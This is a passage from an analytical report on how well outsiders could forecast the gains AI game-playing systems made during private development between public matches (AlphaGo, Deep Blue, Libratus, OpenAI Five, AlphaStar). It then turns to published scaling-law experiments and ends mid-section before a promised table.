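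A participant on a mailing list for Go programmers used the AlphaGo paper to work out how much weaker the one-machine version became without each of its parts. It lost 813 points without the policy network, 713 without rollouts and 474 without the value network. An outsider could therefore tell that more hardware would add little and that a good new idea might add hundreds of points, but not whether DeepMind had found one.

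DeepMind kept AlphaGo's current results private. Huang (2016) announced the win on DeepMind's behalf in a mailing list thread that shared the paper's title, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. Hideki Kato, a fellow Go programmer, asked in reply when AlphaGo would gain another 400 Elo points. Huang later told the list that DeepMind allowed no statement about the program's strength before the match. Kato also asked why DeepMind had not released the informal games, since the ones AlphaGo lost would be much more informative.

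### Judgements of the October program

Professionals who studied the five formal games mostly thought Lee would have beaten the October program easily. Myungwan Kim (9 dan) reviewed the games in a two-hour video. In *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, on a chess-programming forum, Laskos quoted a summary of the video. According to the summary, Kim thought this version would have no chance against Lee, and said other professionals generally thought it would need a handicap of one or two stones. A participant on the mailing list passed on the opinions of three Chinese players. Ke Jie, then widely considered the best player in the world, gave the program less than a 5% chance against Lee, but thought it might get stronger. Mi Yuting, another world champion, put it at the level of a strong amateur. Li Jie, a former member of the national team, thought it had reached professional level.

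They had good reason, because AlphaGo had sometimes played badly and still won. According to Manning's report, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner in the third game without getting enough in return, but Fan then lost a promising position through a catastrophic mistake. A stronger opponent would probably not have made that mistake.

Some programmers on the list were less sure that the games showed how strong AlphaGo was. One argued that a 5–0 result sets no upper limit on its strength, since it might have played just well enough to beat Fan. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin, so a weak-looking move could be harmless when it was already ahead. Another replied that, by Kim's analysis, AlphaGo had been behind for nearly the whole first game, so some of its moves must really have been weak.

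Cauwet and Teytaud reported in *Human vs Machine*, an article for the news site of the French research organisation CNRS, that DeepMind's engineers, like the professionals, did not think the program that played Fan in October would have beaten Lee. The engineers said that the version they had by the time of the article was much more powerful. Cauwet and Teytaud pointed out that only DeepMind could test this before the match, and concluded that its optimistic prediction might well be right.

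### Predictions for March

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post about the coming match, quotes Lee as saying "I am confident that I can win." *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reports that Lee accepted that AlphaGo could win one day but did not believe it would be ready by March. News outlets reported that Lee lowered his prediction from 5–0 to 4–1 after an explanation of how the program worked.

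Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, commented on the October games for the British Go Journal. She doubted that the version of AlphaGo that played them was strong enough for the world's top professionals, but she thought the March version and Lee Sedol had an equal chance of winning their match. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer compared the program to a child prodigy without experience and expected Lee Sedol to win.

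Kierulf (2016), in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, made the most careful attempt to get from one version to the other. Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, wrote on 2 February that the October version was weaker than Lee, and then listed what DeepMind could do in five months:

- train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million;
- train the rollouts further and use them to improve the value network;
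- adjust the balance between rollouts and the value network;
- add a library of openings, which would let the team change the program's play between games;
- use more computing power and the longer thinking time in the match.

Kierulf also took the fact that DeepMind had chosen the opponent and the date as evidence of strength. But he thought some mistakes would be hard to fix. In the second game against Fan, AlphaGo had played a move that was wrong in that position but would have been right in other circumstances. Training the network on this one position would hardly change what it had learned from 30 million others. Kierulf expected a significantly stronger program and an exciting match, but he predicted that Lee would win the match and lose a game or two.

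Petr Baudis, who wrote the Go program Pachi, also bet on Lee. AlphaGo used a type of search that often misjudged long, complicated fights, and he saw no sign that DeepMind had solved this problem. AlphaGo's good results against Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs, did not show that it had, because those programs shared the weakness and could not exploit it. He thought another fundamental breakthrough since October was possible but unlikely.

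Laskos began with past rates of improvement. The best programs of the previous generation gained about 300 Elo points in a year when that generation was new, around 2006. Laskos thought AlphaGo was at least 300 points behind Lee and doubted that it could catch up in time. Another forum member, Daniel Shawul, then pointed out that three people on the team had called themselves "quietly confident", which they would be unlikely to do if they had only bought more hardware. Laskos revised the forecast to between 200 points below Lee and 300 above.

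The longer history of computer Go would have suggested an even smaller gain. According to the British Go Journal, programs needed nine handicap stones to beat a strong professional in 2008, seven in 2009, four in 2012 and three in 2013. That is an improvement of a little over one stone a year, or half a stone in five months.

The table converts several of these forecasts into gains in Elo points. It uses assumed ratings of 3,500 for Lee and 3,144 for the October program, and treats each predicted match score as the expected score.

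| Forecaster | Prediction for March | Implied gain since October |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, later forecast | Lee wins 4–1 | 115 |
| Kierulf | Lee wins 4–1 or 3–2 | 115 to 286 |
| Hajin Lee | equal chances | 356 |
| Laskos | 200 below Lee to 300 above | 156 to 656 |
| Measured later | AlphaGo won 4–1 | 595 |

Lee's first forecast is consistent with no gain, since a 5–0 win for Lee would have been the most likely result against the October program. Only Laskos's range includes the measured gain, but it is so wide that AlphaGo's chance of winning the match could be anywhere from 9% to 97%.

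### The published gain

DeepMind published the ratings in October 2017, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a later version called AlphaGo Zero. The version that beat Fan was rated 3,144 and the one that beat Lee 3,739. A gain of 595 points means the newer version should score about 97% against the older one. The January 2016 paper had already rated the October version at 3,140, so outsiders knew the starting point almost exactly.

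Lee's rating is less certain. A 2017 forum post, *new version of alphago trained only by playing itself beats existing alphago*, puts it at around 3,500. In February 2016, Laskos guessed that the October program was 300 to 400 points behind Lee, which implies about the same rating. The next table shows how much the results depend on it.

| Assumed rating for Lee | Expected score per game, October version | Expected score per game, March version | Chance of winning the match, October version | Chance of winning the match, March version |
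|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 19% | 88% | 5% | 98% |
| 3,500 | 11% | 80% | 1% | 94% |
| 3,600 | 7% | 69% | 0.3% | 82% |

In the middle row, the March version is 239 points ahead of Lee, so its expected score is 0.80. If the games are independent, its chance of winning all five is 0.8^5, or about 32%. Its chance of winning exactly four is 41%, and exactly three about 21%, so it has a 94% chance of winning at least three. In each row, the program goes from a clear underdog in October to a clear favourite in March. The professionals who gave the October program almost no chance were therefore about right, but their judgement was a very poor forecast for March.

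Even an outsider who knew the true rate of improvement, 595 points in 152 days, would have made the same mistake by counting only the 42 days since the announcement. They would have predicted a gain of 164 points, and therefore a 10% chance that AlphaGo would win the match.

### Ratings from games between programs

These calculations compare Lee's rating, which came from games against other professionals, with AlphaGo's ratings, which came mostly from games between programs, including earlier versions of itself. Only a few games against people connect the two scales. As Baudis had warned about Crazy Stone and Zen, similar programs may share a weakness that none of them can exploit. A newer version may also be especially good at beating an older one whose play it has learned from. In either case, a 595-point improvement against other programs could mean a smaller improvement against people.

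Handicaps suggest a gain of a similar size, though they too come from DeepMind's own tests. In May 2017, DeepMind said that the version that beat Lee could give the version that beat Fan three stones. If the October version needed one or two stones against Lee, as Kim said, an improvement of three stones would put the March version ahead of him. The history of computer Go suggested a gain of half a stone in five months, so three stones would be about six times as much. But the conversion between stones and points is rough. Laskos guessed 300 points per stone, and DeepMind's figures imply about 200.

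The match was too short to show precisely how much AlphaGo had improved. A 4–1 result fits best with a lead of about 240 points, almost exactly what the ratings give, but a 95% confidence interval for five games runs from about 160 points behind Lee to more than 900 ahead. Professionals who watched the games also had trouble telling a stronger player from a change in style. Conn reports that Michael Redmond (9 dan), who commented on the first game, found AlphaGo much more aggressive than in October but did not know whether it had improved or was adapting to a stronger opponent. After the second game, Redmond said its play was different from October and was impressed that its dangerous-looking moves worked.

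### Game four

AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game until Lee's move 78, which Google's posts from the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, call brilliant. AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move but still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. By move 87 the estimate had dropped sharply, and the program played a series of very bad moves. It resigned after Lee's move 180.

Huang explained the failure at a talk in June 2016, by which time the team had fixed the problem. AlphaGo's networks had rated Lee's move unlikely, so the search had not found a good reply to it. The commentator David Ormerod had suspected a similar cause after the game, because this kind of search saves time by skipping moves that seem irrelevant and occasionally skips an important one.

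Baudis had predicted roughly this kind of collapse, although AlphaGo lost only one of the five games. Even with an 80% chance of winning each game, AlphaGo would lose at least one game out of five about two thirds of the time, so the loss is not evidence that its rating of 3,739 was too high. A rating averages results over many games and does not show whether the losses come from bad luck or from a type of position that an opponent could look for again.

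DeepMind could measure AlphaGo's average strength against its own programs as often as it liked, but a move to which its networks assigned a low probability would rarely come up in those games. After the second game, Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said he hoped that playing someone as talented as Lee would expose weaknesses. A developer's private tests may therefore predict the match result well and still miss a serious fault.

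### Where the gain came from

Very little of the gain seems to have come from the hardware used during play. DeepMind replaced the 176 GPUs with 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) includes a chart showing that the new setup used only about a quarter as much power as the old one. But the TPUs did more work per watt, and AlphaGo's total computing power was reportedly similar in both matches. The Economist reported that AlphaGo used 280 GPUs in the match with Lee. If that were right, the hardware tests would suggest an extra 28 points.

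DeepMind gained more by tuning AlphaGo's many adjustable settings, which it did several times with an automatic method. The last round before the match raised the program's win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%, which corresponds to 119 points. Tuning was one of the improvements on Kierulf's list. Laskos had also noticed that the paper reported testing only a few ways to combine rollouts with the value network, and guessed that a better balance could add more than 100 points.

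Subtracting 119 and 28 from 595 leaves about 450 points for the networks, their training data and other changes to the search, including earlier rounds of tuning. The estimate is rough because gains from different tests do not add up exactly, but it shows that most of the improvement came from changes the published hardware tests had not measured.

The published ratings came from tests that held AlphaGo's networks fixed and varied the number of processors used during a game. The flattening curve was therefore the wrong basis for predicting that five more months would bring little improvement. Laskos was right that more hardware during play could not add much. Baudis, despite his doubts about the match, noticed that AlphaGo's approach made unusually good use of computing power in training, but the published ratings did not show how playing strength changed with that computing power.

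Shawul may also have been too pessimistic in judging the policy network by how well it predicted human moves. It already predicted 57% of them, so he thought that it might be close to the best possible and that more training might not help much. But people often have several reasonable moves to choose from, so no network can predict every human move, however well it plays. Laskos had argued earlier in the same discussion that small improvements in prediction could bring large gains in strength. He guessed that raising the accuracy of the fast rollout policy from 24% to 27% might add 200 points.

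### Master and Zero

AlphaGo continued to improve after the match. On 29 December 2016, a new version called AlphaGo Master began playing professionals anonymously online, and it won all 60 games. In May 2017, Master beat Ke Jie 3–0. DeepMind rated Master at 4,858, which is 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee.

The rate of this improvement depends on when Master reached that rating. If Master had reached it by the time the online games began, AlphaGo gained about 118 points a month after the match with Lee, almost the same as the 119 a month between the matches with Fan and Lee. If Master reached it only in May 2017, the rate was about 80 points a month. Either way, using the October-to-March gain to predict the next one would have been much more accurate than expecting progress to stop.

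AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, without human games. It used one network instead of two and no rollouts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48.

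DeepMind then trained a larger Zero network for 40 days. It passed the version that beat Lee (rated 3,739) after about three days and Master (4,858) after 21, and finished at 5,185. It beat Master by 89 games to 11. Its rating rose by about 62 points a day between days 3 and 21, but by only 17 a day between days 21 and 40. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from day 21 would have predicted a final rating of about 6,040, which is about 850 points too high.

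The gains were much steadier per doubling of training time. The rate was about 400 points per doubling from day 3 to day 21 and about 350 from day 21 to day 40. If that pattern had continued, extending the 40-day run by half would have added roughly 200 points. A published training curve makes this kind of forecast possible, but nobody outside DeepMind had such a curve for AlphaGo in early 2016.

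Even if DeepMind had published the training curve of the program that beat Lee, it would not have helped anyone predict the next version, or that a different method could overtake that program in 36 hours. Zero's gains shrank quickly from day to day, while the best AlphaGo rating rose by about 2,000 points in two years because DeepMind kept changing the networks and the way it trained them.

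## Other contests with a period of private development

Developers have tested several other game-playing systems against strong humans, improved them in private and tested them again. Four cases are well documented: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, two successive poker programs from Carnegie Mellon University, OpenAI's team of bots for the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

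### Deep Blue, February 1996 to May 1997

Deep Blue lost a six-game match to Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game and drew two others. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, over fourteen months later, Deep Blue won 3½–2½.

According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, so they were predicting that Deep Blue would do no better than in the first match. Kasparov had worked out the program's weaknesses during that match, and his rating had since risen to a personal record of 2820.

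Schaeffer and Plaat write that outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chess chips for the new version of Deep Blue and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had been working on the program full time since August 1996. IBM also said the machine was twice as fast as before, at about 200 million positions per second. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, played exhibition games around the country, but Kasparov complained that IBM would not show him the full machine's practice games, while its team could study hundreds of his.

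Benjamin's test games exposed gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, which the engineers then corrected. The new chips also judged positions better. According to an article from the reference publisher EBSCO, most commentators undervalued both improvements. Commentators could easily compare the two machines' speeds, but they had no similar measure of chess knowledge. Murray Campbell, one of the developers, later said of Kasparov in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, "He wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996."

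Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, and nearly everyone then expected him to win the match easily. Benjamin was disappointed, because his own testing had convinced him that the machine could play much better. In the second game, Kasparov chose a closed position, a type Deep Blue was reputed to play badly, and lost. Benjamin's private tests had shown the machine's strength more accurately than its latest public game.

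Deep Blue scored two points out of six against Kasparov in 1996 and three and a half out of six in 1997. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to ratings 120 points below Kasparov's and 58 points above it, which would be a gain of about 180 points. But a difference of one and a half points between two six-game matches could easily arise by chance. In the 1997 match, Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the last after a well-known opening blunder. A draw in the second game would have tied the match 3–3 and reduced the estimated gain to 120 points.

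### From Claudico to Libratus

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em against four leading specialists in April and May 2015. In this form of poker, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Claudico lost by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Ganzfried (2015) explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the organisers dealt every hand twice, with the cards reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. Even so, the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

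Twenty months later, in January 2017, the university's new program Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands against four professionals, two of whom had also played Claudico. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that this match was 50% longer, at 120,000 hands, and that its result was statistically significant. The university's result improved by about 24 big blinds per 100 hands between the two matches. For comparison, Doug Polk, whom several players ranked first in the world, won a 2013 challenge against another professional by 24.67. Bookmakers had reportedly made Libratus a 4 or 5 to 1 underdog.

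Ganzfried, who helped create Claudico, wrote that the team replaced the full game with a much smaller one that allowed only a few bet sizes, then spent several months computing a strategy for it on 961 processor cores. When an opponent bet some other amount, Claudico treated it as one of the nearby sizes. In one hand, these approximations made it act as if it had put about 7,000 chips into the pot when it had put in close to 10,000. It folded, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify staying in.

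More computing time on the same simplified game would not have fixed this. Adding bet sizes would have narrowed the gaps between them, but the simplified game had to stay small enough to solve. Polk thought Claudico was strongest in the last betting round, where it calculated a new strategy during the hand.

The university's researchers wrote Libratus from scratch and used over 15 million core-hours of computation, compared with two to three million for Claudico. Libratus calculated new strategies from an earlier point in the hand and could include the opponent's actual bet in the calculation. During the match, it also improved its strategy overnight in places where the professionals had been finding weaknesses. A reader of Ganzfried's article in late 2015 could have identified Claudico's main fault and the most promising part to develop, but could not have known whether the researchers would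 succeed.

### OpenAI Five, August 2018 to April 2019

OpenAI Five was an AI system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It lost both its games against professional teams at The International, the game's annual world championship, on 22 and 23 August 2018. On 13 April 2019, less than eight months later, it beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0.

In *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, OpenAI (2019) attributed the system's improvement between its losses in August 2018 and its win in April 2019 to eight times as much training compute. OpenAI was already using most of the project's computers to train the system when it lost, so it added compute by training for longer. The bots had played the equivalent of 10,000 years of Dota by August and 45,000 years by April. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

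By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a gain of 1,200 points, or 400 for each doubling of compute. The true gain was probably smaller because, as OpenAI points out, the two versions played on the current edition of the game, while the August version had trained on an older one.

Besides training the system for longer, OpenAI also enlarged its network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the major changes to the system during its ten months of training. On 26 August, three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory layer, increasing the network's parameters from 44 million to 157 million. The team had developed ways to transfer what the old network had learned to the new one, so it did not have to restart training. The larger network helps explain why compute grew eightfold while playing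 experience grew only four and a half times.

Berner and colleagues also chart the system's rating against training compute using TrueSkill, a scale on which a lead of about 8.3 points means an 80% win rate. Random play scores 0, a simple hand-written bot about 105 and the version that beat OG 254. The rating rose rapidly to 200 and then much more slowly. A 99.9% win rate corresponds to roughly 30 points, so the first eighth of the compute probably brought the system to about 225, and the other seven eighths added only 30. But those 30 points separated the version that lost to professionals from the one that beat the world champions.

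The chart bends upward at about 600 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). Around then, OpenAI gave the bots control of a new action and moved them to a new edition of the game. All versions of the bots were rated on the final edition, which put the earlier ones at a disadvantage, and Berner and colleagues believe this contributed to the bend.

After the match, OpenAI trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days over two months, compared with 770 for the version that beat OG, and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The original run had levelled off below Rerun's strength, so an outsider who used its curve to predict what 150 petaflop/s-days could achieve would have expected a much weaker system. OpenAI could not have started with Rerun,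 though, because it found the final settings during the original run.

OpenAI also had private results before both public tests that suggested the correct outcome. Two weeks before The International, the bots lost two of three games to the professional team Team Secret. Between October and February, they won all ten of their private games against three other professional teams. OG, like Kasparov against Deep Blue, had to plan around what it believed its opponent's weaknesses were. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with a lineup meant to exploit the bots' trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play.

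OpenAI's own forecasts were sometimes wrong. Training had slowed very little when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, so it expected the same when it added more. The team spent several weeks training with up to 25, but the system's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was not improving fast enough to be ready by April. OpenAI therefore held the match with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

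In April the teams also took turns choosing heroes, whereas at The International the lineups were fixed in advance. In a blog post on the match, Irpan (2019) describes an earlier OpenAI program for choosing heroes, which estimated the win rate of every possible combination. If the April version worked similarly, part of the improvement against professionals may have come from better lineups.

### AlphaStar, December 2018 to October 2019

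AlphaStar first beat the professional player Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by 5–0. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score on 19 December 2018. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), includes a chart of the agents' estimated ratings in MMR, the scale used by StarCraft's online service. The agents that played TLO were rated about 5,500, and those that played MaNa nearly 7,000. With that gap, the newer agents should have beaten the older ones in more than 99% of games, yet the two match scores were the same. MaNa was also a harder opponent, because TLO was playing a race (one of the game's three factions) that he did not normally use.

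In these matches, AlphaStar received information about all visible units on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera to see different areas in detail. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said on an online forum that the team had relaxed this restriction mostly to save computation. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera. MaNa beat a prototype of that version in a live exhibition game in January 2019.

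MaNa's defeat of the prototype with a restricted camera view is weak evidence that AlphaStar won in December only because of its wider view. It was a single game, like AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol. The prototype had also trained for just 7 days, compared with 14 for the December system, and MaNa now had the experience of five earlier games. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera version was rated above 7,000, almost as strong as a version without the restriction.

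DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar succeeded in December because of better decisions, not its interface. Later tests suggest that the interface did matter somewhat. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, compares agents that had only learned to imitate human players. Against the strongest built-in opponent they faced, these agents won 87% of games with the camera restriction and 96% without it. If a developer removed the restriction between two tests, the agent would therefore appear to have improved even if its strategy were no better.

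DeepMind next tested AlphaStar in anonymous games on StarCraft's online service. The final version had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement, the main changes since January were a camera view, stricter limits on the rate of actions, all three races instead of one, and the normal online maps. DeepMind had restarted training from agents that imitated humans, without using the agents from earlier experiments. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, about six times the chip time used in December (14 days on 16 chips).

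The best published rating fell from nearly 7,000 for the December version to 6,275 for the October version, but the two ratings are not comparable. The first was DeepMind's internal estimate for one race on one map, and the second came from games against humans under stricter conditions. If they were on the same scale, the December version would win about 90% of games against the October version. DeepMind may have improved the program considerably, but we could not tell by comparing these ratings.

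Even the direction of such an effect can be hard to guess. Vinyals and colleagues found that stricter limits on actions made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but so did looser limits. They suggest that an agent with looser limits spends more effort on perfecting small fights and less on learning different strategies. TLO said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that, before the restrictions, AlphaStar often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack.

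In the new training run, AlphaStar improved quickly and then more slowly. The imitation agents were in the top 16% of players, the agents after 27 days in the top 0.5%, and the final agents in the top 0.15%. The researchers stopped testing the 27-day agents early because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised. The agents' rating was still rising, so they were probably somewhat stronger than their result.

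DeepMind published the result on 30 October 2019, ten months after the match with MaNa, but it had submitted the paper by 30 August. The gain therefore took at most a little over eight months.

### Where the gains came from

The table adds AlphaGo for comparison and lists AlphaStar's extra week of training separately.

| System | Time between tests | Results | Estimated gain | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
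| AlphaGo | 5 months | Won 5–0, then 4–1 against a much stronger player | 595 Elo points | Retrained networks, better settings |
| Deep Blue | 14 months | Lost 2–4, then won 3½–2½ | About 180 Elo points, very uncertain | Better evaluation, twice the speed |
| Claudico and Libratus | 20 months | Lost by 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands, then won by 14.7 | 24 big blinds per 100 hands | New program, at least five times the compute |
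| OpenAI Five | 8 months | Lost 0–2, then won 2–0 | Up to about 1,200 Elo points | Eight times the compute, larger network |
| AlphaStar, TLO to MaNa | About 1 week | Won 5–0 twice | About 1,500 MMR, internal estimate | Continued training |
| AlphaStar, December to ladder test | At most 8 months | Won 5–0, then ranked above 99.8% of players | No comparable measurement | New training run, six times the chip time per agent |

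Only AlphaStar's extra week was just more of the same training. OpenAI Five came close, since OpenAI continued one run for ten months, but OpenAI also enlarged the network and changed many other details. The developers of Deep Blue, Libratus and the later AlphaStar built substantially new systems. In all four contests, the developers also used much more computing power, though Deep Blue used it to search for moves during the game rather than for training.

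An outsider who assumed that the developer would keep running the old system would have been roughly right about only one of the four longer intervals. But the table does not provide a typical rate of improvement to use instead, because the rates vary widely. Deep Blue gained about 12 Elo points a month, AlphaGo 119 and OpenAI Five perhaps as many as 155. The same number of points can also represent very different amounts of work in different games.

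### Which rematches take place

These cases also make large gains look more common than they are. Developers usually hold rematches when they expect to do better, and those who have made little progress can wait or abandon the project. Historians of AI have more reason to write about a dramatic reversal than about a second defeat.

Suppose 100 developers lose a public match, and a year later 30 of them have made a large improvement. Those 30 would each win a rematch 80% of the time, and the others 10%. If all 100 played again, 31 would win. Now suppose 90% of the improved developers ask for a rematch but only 20% of the others do. There would be 41 rematches and 23 wins, a success rate of 56% instead of 31%. These numbers are invented, but rematches would overstate the success rate for all developers whenever those with better systems are more likely to return.

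Past rematches that developers requested are a suitable comparison for predicting the result of another requested rematch, because in each case the developer chose to ask for it. They are a poor guide to how much a system will improve in an ordinary five months with no test planned.

Some periods of private development ended in a loss. Kasparov easily beat Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in 1989, and after seven more years of work Deep Blue still lost the 1996 match. According to Weeks, in *IBM Challenge Rematch*, Kasparov offered the 1997 rematch and IBM accepted. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM had received an estimated $250 million worth of free advertising from the 1996 match, so it had a good reason to accept even if it doubted that it would win.

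Developers can also stop testing when they are ahead. IBM retired Deep Blue within months of its victory, and OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor two days after the match with OG. Neither company gave the losing side a chance to prepare for the improved version and play it again.

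## Controlled training experiments

A pair of matches gives only two measurements of a system, too few to show how its strength depends on training. Researchers can learn more by training many versions with different amounts of compute, fitting a curve to the versions that used less, and checking whether it predicts the strength of those that used more. A developer can do this before every large run. Outsiders mostly can't, because they have fewer computers and don't know the developer's methods, but they can read published experiments.

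### Predicting the loss of a language model

The 2020 power laws of Kaplan and colleagues described how loss falls with model size, data and compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised a formula that combines model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and E is the floor on the loss. Compute, C, is proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. If the developer chooses the N and D that minimize the loss for each budget, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This is the power law with a floor from the theory section, with αβ/(α+β) as the exponent.

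Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended about five times the parameters and twice the text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that early language models were undertrained because of the 2020 advice. A developer could therefore get a better model from the same compute by training a smaller model on more text, and an outsider who extended the 2020 curve would have missed that gain. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and tune training settings, which matter most in small models.

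The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a power law fitted to smaller models had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Before training ended, OpenAI also recorded predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group. The method only works if smaller models sometimes solve the problems, because it can't extrapolate from a success rate of zero. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

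A good fit also takes a lot of tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no law with 4 combinations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An outsider who trains a handful of small models may therefore conclude that progress is unpredictable when the models are just badly tuned.

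### Playing strength and compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the return curve for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training, played each pair against each other 1,024 times, and compared the best versions with a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

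Each network improved along a rough S-curve and then levelled off. But the best result across all the networks for a given amount of compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, and a 50% increase in compute adds about 88. Jones's rule of thumb is that the player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the games. At the same rate, AlphaGo's gain of 595 points would have taken about 15 times the compute. The rate differs between games, however, and OpenAI Five's win rate implied up to 400 points per doubling.

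The curves for small boards also predicted the curves for larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found similar compute scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones also compared training with search during play. A network with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A developer whose training is behind schedule can therefore compensate with more search during the match. An outsider who doesn't know how much search a program used can't tell from its play how well a developer such as DeepMind had trained its networks.

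Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested longer-range forecasts in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they ran every program on the same 1,024 game instances and counted the program with the higher score as the winner. They fitted a line to the ratings from runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and extended it to runs 10 and 100 times the size of the largest.

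| Game | Compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10× | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 100× | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10× | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100× | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The largest error was 81 points, enough to turn an even match into one where the stronger side scores about 61%. That is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the forecasts of the gain were less accurate. With the model sizes that the researchers' own law recommended, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 points in Starpilot, where the line's forecast was 241, and 123 in Craftax, where it was 224.

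The choice of measure mattered too. Zheng and colleagues also fitted lines to the average game score, and these extrapolated much worse. In Craftax, the score didn't follow a line even within the fitted range.

The overall trend also hid a temporary reversal in Craftax. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. The researchers think this happened because the program first learned to fight enemies, then gave up fighting as it learned to enter a dungeon. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model had the advantage because it gets more practice for the same compute.

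The researchers' largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, while the best published result had been 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record. The jump would have looked sudden to anyone who followed only published scores, but the researchers had forecast it fairly accurately from runs a hundredth of the size.

### Reinforcement learning curves in language models

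Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for similar regularities in the RL stage of language models. They trained models mainly on maths problems with answers that a program can check. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve:

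R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach if it went on forever. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A lower C_mid or a higher B gets a run near its ceiling sooner without raising the ceiling.

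Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The next table shows what those values imply.

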